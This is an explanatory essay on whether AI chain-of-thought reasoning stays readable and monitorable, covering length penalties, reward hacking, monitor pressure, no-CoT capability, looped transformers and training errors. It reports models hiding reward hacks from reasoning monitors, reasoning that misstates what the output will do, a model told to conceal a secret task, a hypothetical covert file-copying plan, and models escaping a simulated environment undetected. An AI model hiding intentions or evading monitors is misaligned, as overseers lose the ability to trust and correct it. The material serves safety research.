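The token counts cover only a few words and one passage, and they test only the abbreviations, so they can't show that the whole style is inefficient. Leaving out verbs and other small words does save tokens, and the length penalty may well have encouraged it. But a model can respond to a length penalty by writing more like a person in a hurry, without inventing a language. The analyst had the same impression after reading hundreds of chains of thought from several openly available models, though this was one person's reading and not a measurement.

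Critics of the analysis replied that reasoning can become illegible without turning into a new language. Many people can't read a colleague's private notes, or even their own after a year, although every word is English, because the writer left out what was obvious at the time and used some words in a sense that nobody else knows. A model's notes could become just as hard to use as evidence of what it was doing, even if the model wasn't trying to hide anything.

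The two sides disagree less than it may seem. The analyst considers drift towards equally good but less familiar usage unlikely, but accepts that it is a separate risk and says the analysis doesn't argue against it. Animal names that lose a vowel are easy to decode, especially when the model writes out a key first, as V3.2 did. The new uses of "scoreboard" and "aggregator" come with no key. The V3.2 evidence counts against the idea that length penalties are producing an alien code, but it has little bearing on words that keep their spelling and change their meaning.

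### What outsiders can see

Anyone can download R1 or QwQ and read everything it writes, but the strongest commercial models are harder to study. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has kept its reasoning models' raw chains of thought private since it released the first one in 2024, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. When an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, the company published what it called a rewritten summary of the reasoning, written by two human experts with the help of another model. A summary like this can be easy to follow even if the original reasoning was not.

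Outsiders therefore depend on excerpts that someone else has chosen. Researchers looking for strange behaviour tend to print strange examples, and companies may prefer clear ones. The joint study of o3 reduced this problem by printing randomly selected passages next to the chosen ones and counting words across whole sets of transcripts. There is less evidence of this kind for later models. A paper on whether models can control their reasoning includes two chains of thought from GPT-5.2. Neither contains o3's odd words, but two examples are too few to establish how common such words are.

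It is also hard to infer much about training from a readable chain of thought. People who have compared many models, including some who have read a lot of reasoning from DeepSeek, Google and xAI models, generally find o3's the strangest. They conclude that o3 is an exception, since several of the others are more capable and still write fairly ordinary English. Their opponents answer that companies may have trained those models to write clearly, on purpose or by accident, so their readability doesn't show what outcome rewards alone would produce. That is possible, but if hidden training can explain any readable model, and every unreadable one counts as the natural result, no released model could be evidence against the view that outcome rewards alone make reasoning unreadable.

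## Can a penalty preserve readable text but not its meaning?

In Lee and colleagues' translation game, a reward for fluent English restored the small grammatical words but hardly any of the lost nouns and verbs. Developers of reasoning models can face a similar problem when they penalize the content of a chain of thought.

A model in training sometimes earns reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the model writes about a hack before using it, an obvious response is to penalize it for writing about the hack. But the penalty depends only on the text, so the model can avoid it either by giving up the hack or by no longer mentioning it.

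### Penalising a mention and rewarding a reader

Suppose a model always earns a reward of 1 for a shortcut and an average of 0.6 for an honest attempt. Developers could subtract 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, or add 0.5 whenever a reader can correctly tell from the reasoning whether the model took one.

| Attempt | No pressure | Penalty for mentions | Bonus for an accurate reader |
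| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model gets the most reward under the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, and under the bonus by taking the shortcut and mentioning it. The bonus therefore keeps the text informative, but only a change to the task reward would give the model a reason to solve the task honestly.

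The penalty can still reduce shortcuts for a while. Suppose that 1% of attempts are unmentioned shortcuts and the rest are split evenly between honest attempts and mentioned shortcuts. The average reward is about 0.55. In the simplified model of training that Sinha and colleagues use, the push on each kind of attempt is its share multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. The push is 0.023 for honest attempts and 0.004 for unmentioned shortcuts, so honest attempts gain more at first. Once mentioned shortcuts have nearly disappeared, the average is close to 0.6, honest attempts no longer have an advantage, and unmentioned shortcuts start to take over.

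Real training runs have shown a similar pattern. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) added a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward. A little optimisation made the agents more capable and better behaved. When optimised too much, they still took shortcuts at a significant rate, but their reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Baker and colleagues warn that this change is hard to notice and suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by giving up the improvement in behaviour that strong pressure on the reasoning might bring.

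### Google's training run

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Between its start and end, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

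The 61% figure measures the fall in hacking terms, not in shortcuts, and the two could differ greatly. Suppose the model took 26% more shortcuts, as the 26% rise may imply. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end, it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and leaving out 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Much of the fall in hacking terms would then come from the model writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. Someone who tracked only those terms would have thought the problem was more than half solved, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

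Google also did a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the other run. Without the comparison, the model might just have written less about shortcuts as it became used to them. But one pair of runs isn't enough to tell how much the effect varies by chance, or how large it would be with stronger pressure or longer training. When the grader could see the reasoning, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of training, and it is unclear from the figures whether that share would have kept falling.

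The effect may also depend on the model. Cheng points out that Gemini models tend to be better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when a test requires it. A model with less control might respond more slowly to the same pressure.

Developers can accidentally put pressure on a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an unnoticed technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function.

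### When only the output earns reward

OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons why reasoning that nobody penalizes should stay informative. The model learns that it can write anything there without punishment, and training favours whatever reasoning most helps it earn a high reward. Consistent with this, Guan and colleagues detected a loss of monitorability when they deliberately put direct pressure on the reasoning, but found that ordinary reinforcement learning did not materially reduce it in the models they studied.

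Leaving the reasoning unpenalised may not be enough, however. The same network produces both the reasoning and the output, so training it to avoid certain content in the output could make it avoid that content in the reasoning too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites work by Drori and colleagues (2025) on this kind of spillover, but its own experiments concern a different problem, in which the reward favours something other than what the prompt asks for.

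They trained three models on three tasks, using two versions of the reward for each. The control version matched the instructions and the other contradicted them.

- **Length.** The prompt set a maximum number of words. The contradictory reward paid only for answers that exceeded it.
- **Judging.** The model scored two responses that people had liked equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude. The contradictory reward was highest when the model gave Gemini's response 0.9 and Claude's 0.1.
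- **Coding.** The prompt asked for a solution to a programming problem. The contradictory reward paid for code that passed at least one test and failed at least one other.

Neither reward depended on the reasoning. A separate language model then read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal.

The models learned the contradictory behaviour in 87% of cases on average, but the monitor flagged only 18% of those cases. On the length task, some answers were three times the limit, although the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. On the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. Some coding runs ended with reasoning as short as "Output code", while others still drafted the solution in the reasoning, where the monitor could spot the faults.

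A much stronger monitor scored higher than a weak one on the length and coding tasks, where the reasoning contained useful clues. For instance, a long list of topics suggested a long answer. Both monitors caught the same number of biased judgements, because the reasoning behind those judgements gave the stronger monitor nothing more to detect.

In the length and judging tasks, the model kept writing about the task in its prompt while its outputs moved away from that task. Someone comparing the text before and after training might therefore find little wrong. The words kept their ordinary meanings, but a reader could no longer use "I should stay under the limit" to predict what the model would do.

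This also helps explain why Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability often improved during reinforcement learning. Most of their tests put a hint in the prompt, and Yan and Hewitt point out that a monitor can catch such a hint by matching it to a mention in the reasoning. A preference learned from the reward isn't in the prompt, so the model may have no reason to write about it.

Monitorability could fall without the contradiction. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, monitorability fell further for two of the models and rose for the third, which listed more of the topics it planned to cover. But all three tasks reward behaviour that is simple to describe, and on the length and judging tasks that behaviour is also easy to produce without much reasoning. A shortcut that takes several steps to work out might leave more evidence in the text.

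### Rewarding informative reasoning

Yan and Hewitt then tried to make the reasoning describe the reward, without telling the model's trainers in advance what was wrong with it.

1. Train the model once and save its outputs and rewards along the way.
2. Give another language model a selection of these and have it propose eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. Add each description to the prompt of an untrained copy, and keep the one that raises the copy's reward the most.
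4. Start training again, with that description in the prompt for half of the attempts. When updating the model, leave the description out, so that the model learns to supply it in its own reasoning.

The table shows averages across the three models. Monitorability is the share of attempts flagged after training on the contradictory reward, multiplied by the share correctly cleared after training on the control reward. Guessing would again score 0.25.

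| Task | Contradictory behaviour, ordinary training | Monitorability, ordinary training | Contradictory behaviour, with description | Monitorability, with description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 100% | 0.32 | 78% | 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% | 0.02 | 100% | 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% | 0.17 | 60% | 0.82 |

The reasoning now included sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution", and the monitor flagged 85% of the contradictory outputs instead of 18%. As in the example with the bonus for an accurate reader, the behaviour mostly continued. The exception was one model on the length task, which exceeded the limit only 45% of the time after this training. The training also led to false alarms on the judging task, where models that had learned the correct reward explained that they were aiming for a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor often treated this as a sign of a hidden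 goal.

A model could learn to recite the description without using it. To test how the reasoning affected the output, Yan and Hewitt gave reasoning from the trained models to untrained copies and had the copies write the output. On the coding task, reasoning from the description-trained models raised the rate of faulty solutions by 28 percentage points more than ordinary reasoning did. On the length task, the two kinds of reasoning had almost the same effect, because a long list of topics leads to a long answer whether or not the text mentions the reward. So reasoning can strongly influence the output without revealing to a monitor what the model is about to do.

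Anwar and colleagues reward informative reasoning more directly. For a given prompt, their objective increases the mutual information between the reasoning and the output,

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

where H is entropy, as in the measure of concept leakage. Suppose half of a model's outputs are safe and half are unsafe, and only that distinction matters. If the reasoning always reveals which is coming, the mutual information is one bit. If the same kind of reasoning precedes both, it is zero.

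This objective needs no human labels and no monitor. Anwar and colleagues tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through training to shorten the reasoning, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models that had not lost monitorability.

Mutual information, like success in Lewis's signalling game, doesn't tie words to their ordinary usage, so something else has to. If a model wrote "safe" before every unsafe output and "unsafe" before every safe one, the reasoning would still carry one bit, but an English speaker would always misjudge the output.

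### Safety training and o3's repeated words

Training on the content of reasoning can also make its form worse. For example, the loops of "disclaim" and "illusions" seem to have come mostly from o3's safety training, in which OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach the model to reason about written safety policies. Yan and Hewitt modelled the last step of their method on deliberative alignment. In that step, a model writes its reasoning with guidance in the prompt, then learns from that reasoning with the guidance removed.

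The evidence comes from one model, so it can't show which part of the safety training caused the loops. The examples may have come from models with odd habits, which imitation then strengthened. DeepSeek had more success with examples for R1 that human annotators had filtered and corrected.

OpenAI found that versions of o3 from before safety training used words such as "watchers" and "aggregator" with changed meanings. Removing the repetition would make o3's reasoning look far better but could leave those meanings unchanged.

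### Which pressures protect meaning?

Two thought experiments help distinguish pressures that support meaning from those that support appearance. The first shuffles the texts so that each is paired with the input or output of a different attempt. If the average score stays the same, the pressure doesn't depend on any link between the text and what it is about. The second swaps the meanings of two words everywhere, both for the system and for anything that learns alongside it. If the score stays the same, the pressure doesn't depend on how people use words.

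| Pressure | Does shuffling lower the score? | Does trading meanings lower the score? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language-consistency bonus | No | No |
| Fluency score | No | Slightly, if the new usage is unusual |
| Penalty for mentioning shortcuts | No | No |
| Mutual information alone | Yes | No |
| A listener that learns with the speaker | Yes | No |
| A fixed listener trained on human captions | Yes | Yes |
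| Visual grounding | Yes | Yes |
| Concept labels | Yes | Yes |

The last three tie the text, imperfectly, to both its subject and human usage. A concept slot can match its label and still leak other information, and a fixed listener can accept messages that confuse people. A verifier like the one Kirchner and colleagues used belongs in this group when the question is whether a solution is correct, but it gives much less protection to statements about the model's own intentions.

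Developers usually have no labels for a model's intentions. A person can label the colour of a bird's wing in a photograph, but can't tell from an ordinary output why the model produced it. Yan and Hewitt knew why because they had designed the faulty rewards themselves, and in Google's run the shortcuts left recognisable features in the solutions. When a shortcut leaves no such features, developers have nothing to compare the reasoning with, and a penalty on its wording is much easier to build than a reward for its accuracy.

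## Do more capable models rely less on readable reasoning?

A language model can come to rely less on its chain of thought even if training puts no pressure on what the chain says, or keeps that pressure constant. A child doing long division writes down every remainder, while a practised adult may write only the answer. If a model improves in a similar way, its answers can depend less on the text it writes, even if that text stays clear and true.

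### Why models need to write

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, normally chooses each token by passing its input once through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the one below, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out before it produces a token. To carry out more, the model writes an intermediate result and reads it back as part of its input. Korbak argues in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that this design forces models to put their reasoning into readable language that developers can monitor.

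This applies only to problems that are too long for the stack, and better training can move that limit. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each depending on the one before. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time without writing it down solves the whole problem about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. If written solutions are right 99% of the time, the advantage of writing shrinks from 39 percentage points to 9. If a length penalty then subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each written solution, writing still raises the first model's average reward but slightly lowers the second's.

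A model's no-CoT capability is how hard a problem it can solve without writing any reasoning. As this capability rises, the model needs its text less on any given problem, but people also give more capable models harder work. Suppose a task takes a person 400 minutes and divides neatly into equal pieces. A model that can do 6 minutes of that work without writing has to record about 67 intermediate results, while one that can do 40 minutes has to record ten. Both models still rely on their text, since neither could finish without writing, but a reader sees far fewer of the steps in the second model's text.

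### Hard problems with no working

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, measures how well they solve maths problems without a chain of thought. It rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

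The jump may be smaller than it looks. AISI's first estimate for Astra, which OpenAI published in the model's September system card, was about 30 minutes. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the system card, AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the estimate, meaning that the model may have seen the test problems, or very similar ones, in training and recalled the answers instead of working them out. AISI also had little time for the test.

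Still, the direction fits AISI's wider findings. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

A test like this measures what a model can do when it has to answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). When allowed to write, the same model may still set out every step and use what it wrote. High no-CoT capability therefore shows that a model could solve a problem without written reasoning. Only an experiment that changes the text can show whether the model relies on that reasoning when it writes it.

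### Perplexity

No-CoT capability seems to depend heavily on pretraining. The usual measure of how well a model predicts the next token is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain on average as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that pretraining minimises.

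*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che et al., 2026) examines how different parts of training at OpenAI affect a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability) and its ability to shape what its chain of thought contains (control). Base models with lower perplexity and some architecture changes improved no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

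Learning to predict text may improve a model's unwritten reasoning because so much human text leaves out the working. A textbook might print "17 × 24 =" followed by "408". To predict the answer, the model has to do the multiplication before it writes anything. So pretraining directly rewards unwritten calculation, though nobody intended it to.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered further evidence in December. The post reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-CoT capability of the models that developers later build from them. It calls on all the leading companies to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done.

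A correlation across models can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of everything else that changes between them. A newer base model usually has more parameters and training data, and sometimes a different design, any of which could improve unwritten reasoning. Even if perplexity doesn't itself affect this reasoning, the correlation could still be useful for prediction. A company knows a base model's perplexity before reinforcement learning starts, so it could estimate how much the finished model will be able to do without writing.

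Comparisons between companies are harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the whole word still has a probability of 1/16, but the model's perplexity is 4.

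*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) nevertheless proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores as a first step. If the link between perplexity and capability without a chain of thought holds, a limit on perplexity would also limit unwritten reasoning, though it would not cover any such reasoning ability added by architecture or later training.

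### Why earlier results looked better

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor through their chains of thought, and that longer chains were generally easier to monitor than short ones. They also found that developers could often replace a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer and was equally capable. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power overall.

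This result about model size agrees with the later work. A smaller model can do less computation before each token, so it has to write more steps to solve the same problem. This also helps explain Astra's chains of thought, which OpenAI describes as shorter or almost empty. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought then has less information, even if every remaining word is clear.

Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. This is also compatible with the newer evidence, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to use written steps well, while pretraining affects how much it can do without them. Timing may have mattered too. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. This suggests that most of OpenAI's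 progress up to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, so studies from that period had little chance to observe how a much better base model would behave.

The record behind that explanation has some weaknesses. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during those years, and the published scores may not correct for this. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the trend is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

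### Control over the text

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning might still write about what it is doing. To hide its intentions from someone reading its chain of thought, it would also need enough control over what it writes to keep them out.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) measured how often models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. The study added these instructions to questions from existing tests, creating more than 13,000 tasks. Thirteen models followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

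Larger models in two openly available families had somewhat more control, though the gains tapered off. Control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, during reinforcement learning on maths. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised control slightly. An automated search found prompts that increased control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

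OpenAI's results six months later were very different. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's figures for chains of thought 750 to 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Because these chains are roughly the same length, Astra's tendency to write less can't explain much of the difference. The figures aren't directly comparable with the 15.4% from March, which covered chains of every length.

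The two lines of work also disagree about reinforcement learning:

| Study | Measure | Larger or better base model | Longer reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guan and colleagues | Monitorability | Lower at equal capability | Higher | No material change |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Control | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Wang, Low and colleagues | Control | – | – | Can be higher |
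| Wang, Low and colleagues | No-CoT capability | Higher | – | – |

Most of the results in the table are consistent with each other, because a model can gain control or no-CoT capability and still write informative text when nothing discourages it. But the table shows control both rising and falling, so the effect of reinforcement learning on control must depend on something else, possibly the training tasks. OLMo-3 was trained only on maths, which did not reward control over its reasoning. A commercial model might also be trained to follow detailed instructions about what to write, and that skill could carry over to its chain of thought. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of training in one model.

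Capability alone doesn't determine control either. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, has more control than any current model. Nobody noticed when it came out because the test did not exist yet. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1 on one version of the test. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests Anthropic's accidental training on chains of thought may explain why its models used to have more control than OpenAI's.

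All these tests rely on explicit instructions. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave out content like this in ordinary use.

### What a model can hide

OpenAI also gave Astra a secret maths problem to solve alongside its main task and told it to avoid detection. Astra could solve such problems, but a monitor looking for unrelated maths, with access to everything Astra wrote and did, caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks it can do without a chain of thought. If so, models' ability to work without a chain of thought roughly limits what they can conceal, and that ability is growing.

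*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a chain of thought can help with a forbidden task without revealing it. A model that meant to copy files in secret could write out a server's backup schedule as part of its normal work, then use it to decide when to copy the files without writing that decision down. The model would need to do only the incriminating part of the reasoning without a chain of thought, not the whole task.

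A model's reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer without any intention to hide it, as in the medical cases where the reasoning omitted the influence of the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues found failures of this kind across four models and three levels of need for the chain of thought.

Astra could also reveal less when it knew that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. If it was doing something undesirable, it could shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Asking it to be less monitorable worked to some extent, but asking it to be more monitorable did not. In a more encouraging preliminary result, Guan and colleagues substantially improved monitorability by asking models follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the replies. Follow-up questions might still work on Astra because, unlike a request to be more monitorable, they come after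 the model has acted.

Developers can also watch what a model does instead of what it writes. Guan and colleagues found that monitors did much better when given only the chain of thought than when given only actions and answers. In AISI's tests, models tried to break out of a simulated computer environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest version, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off, but it still refused to take part in 64% of the runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

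### Reasoning in hidden states

Some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without text by passing its internal activity, or hidden state, to the next step instead of turning it into words. This is called hidden-state or latent reasoning. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits of information. A hidden state consists of thousands of numbers, so it can carry much more detail, but a person can't read it.

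AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 and based partly on interviews with 25 experts, reports disagreement about whether such designs will become dominant. If they did, developers would lose one of their strongest sources of oversight.

A looped transformer, also described as having recurrent depth, makes a smaller change. It passes its input through the same layers several times before choosing each token:

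effective depth = number of layers × number of loops

A model that runs its 48 layers 4 times has an effective depth of 192, without any extra parameters. Any layers that run only once count only once toward the total. The added depth lets the model carry out more dependent steps before writing each token, but long calculations still have to pass through the text.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of loops directly. They used Ouro, a family of small looped models from ByteDance that lets researchers change the number of loops without retraining. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the right answer as a user's guess. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought revealed that Ouro had used the guess.

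Their score allows for cases where the model would have succeeded without the guess, using the same kind of comparison as Bürger and colleagues. If at least half of a model's successes depend on the guess, and the monitor reports the guess's influence in a quarter of all successes, the score is 50%. The table shows results for the smaller model (1.4 billion parameters) when it was prompted not to reveal the guess.

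| Task | Monitorability with 4 loops | Monitorability with 8 loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |

The model's weights did not change, so neither new training nor a new dataset can explain these declines. The model was also about as accurate with 8 loops as with 4 on most tasks, and changes in accuracy did not predict changes in monitorability. But monitorability did not consistently decline on the other two tasks with guesses, and it did not change substantially on three tasks with a different kind of hint.

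The experiment doesn't establish that the extra loops replaced written steps. The clear declines came when the prompt asked for concealment, so the loops may have made the model better at following that request rather than less reliant on written reasoning. In some examples with more loops, the model treated the guess as a separate check on its answer or left it out. Ouro also uses four loops by default, and a model trained to use eight might behave differently.

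Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang then compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. The models also differed in training data and writing style, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it suggests that a looped design doesn't necessarily make a model much harder to monitor, at least in models this small.

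### What is known about Astra's design

Just before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model used a new technique that improved its performance and might have made its reasoning less transparent. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says OpenAI disputed the report. The company agreed that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said this was not intentional and that the model's thinking had not moved into a hidden layer. Every transformer does some of its work in hidden layers, so OpenAI presumably meant that no hidden channel has replaced the written reasoning.

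Public accounts differ in how confidently they describe Astra as a looped transformer. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang call the looped design speculation, and draganover says only that it is reported. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats the use of recurrent depth as established, but describes the amount as small and rejects the claim that Astra reasons mainly in hidden states.

The main dispute is over how Astra's architecture affected monitorability. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence, not to the architecture or to direct pressure on the chain of thought. Its later finding that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning is consistent with this explanation, provided that the change in Astra was too small to matter much.

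*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability can't be the whole explanation. Astra's general abilities would suggest that it could solve problems of 5 to 9 minutes without writing out its reasoning, well short of AISI's first estimate of 30 minutes. The essay also reports that monitorability fell most in tests where the reasoning could be held against the model, such as those involving destructive actions, and barely changed in some others. As a possible cause besides recurrent depth, it suggests that recent pretraining data may include many discussions of how companies monitor chains of thought.

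The forecast of 5 to 9 minutes may also have been too low because general ability may be a poor predictor of no-CoT capability. For years, OpenAI's models became more capable while their perplexity hardly changed. If no-CoT capability depends on perplexity, a sharp improvement in the base model could raise unwritten reasoning much faster than the old trend suggested, even without a change in design. Contamination could also explain some of the excess.

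### Scaling or a change of design?

Astra's pretraining and, by most accounts, its architecture changed together, so researchers would need a comparison that isolates the architecture. They could train a looped and an ordinary model on the same data until both reached the same perplexity, then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the looped model could solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, the difference would be due to its design. To test whether Astra is exceptional, researchers should also leave it out when they fit a trend to existing models, since including it will pull the line towards it.

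Developers' options depend on which cause dominates. A company can avoid looped designs or limit the number of loops, and accept some loss of performance. It can't easily avoid lower perplexity, because better prediction is also how base models become more capable. Pachocki (2026) accepts in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought is "progressively diminishing", although the company still depends on it heavily. Pachocki had earlier joined Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) in calling such monitoring a fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the 2025 paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the European Union's code of practice now turns that request into a filing to its AI Office.

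Developers might also train a model to use its written reasoning even when it doesn't need it. Anwar and colleagues showed that further training can tie a model's output more closely to its reasoning, and they argue that this should not make the model better at selectively controlling how legible its reasoning is. Such a model would rely on its chain of thought because of its training rather than out of need, so later training that rewarded speed or brevity could undo that reliance.

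## Does legibility outlast the training that produced it?

A readable channel might stay readable after developers stop enforcing legibility, because the model has formed a habit. The strictest test would be to train a model under a legibility pressure, then keep training it on its task without that pressure.

Two experiments on small models come close to this design. The translation agents' English deteriorated as soon as seeded iterated learning stopped, but reasoning kept improving after Yu and colleagues switched from example solutions to outcome rewards. Neither result shows what a large model would do over a run as long as R1-Zero's.

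### How much a head start is worth

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty suggests when earlier legibility training should still matter. Suppose this training cuts the share of unreadable text from 1% to 0.01%. Developers then remove the pressure, use the resulting model as the reference for the KL penalty, and train on a task where unreadable text earns 0.02 more reward. The table shows the share of unreadable text at the optimum.

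| β | Without legibility training | With legibility training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With β at 0.001, both models end up the same, so legibility training can only delay the change. How long it does so depends on how quickly rare outputs spread. If the odds of unreadable text rise by a fixed percentage with each update, as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis would imply, making such text a hundred times rarer only doubles the time it takes to reach half of all outputs. In Sinha and colleagues' simplified model, outputs spread more slowly the rarer they are, and the same hundredfold reduction makes the change take about 90 times as long. Real training follows neither pattern exactly, so a habit of legibility could fade early in a run or outlast any run that a company could afford.

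### Anthropic's models

Among leading models, Anthropic's Claude family comes closest to a natural experiment. People who follow the question say the company has acknowledged rewarding reasoning text directly in its earlier models and stopping with the Claude 4.5 generation. They add that the newer models, before their own reinforcement learning, still learned from reasoning written by the older ones. This account is second-hand, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 supports part of it. In a note added that December, the company says it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

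Later Claude models don't show how well inherited legibility lasts without pressure, because graders kept seeing the reasoning by accident, which restored the pressure. The table combines Anthropic's disclosures with those that Redwood Research and its readers collected.

| Model | Did graders see the reasoning? |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 4 | Yes, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear |
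| Opus 4.5 | No, according to Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6 | Yes, through two separate errors, one of them small and mostly near the end of training |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes, through the larger of those errors |
| Mythos Preview | Yes, in about 8% of episodes, through the same error |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes, in 7.8% of episodes |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes, but much less often |
| Mythos 5 | Yes, in a small fraction of episodes |

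A grader that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily reward or penalise it. The error behind the 8% figure affected office work, tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and a few scientific and technical problems. One reader of Redwood Research's post argues that graders on such tasks would check only whether the model had finished the job. Another replies that a grader might still mark down a model for writing that it intends to cheat. Anthropic could settle this by changing only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood Research recommends this check to catch such errors.

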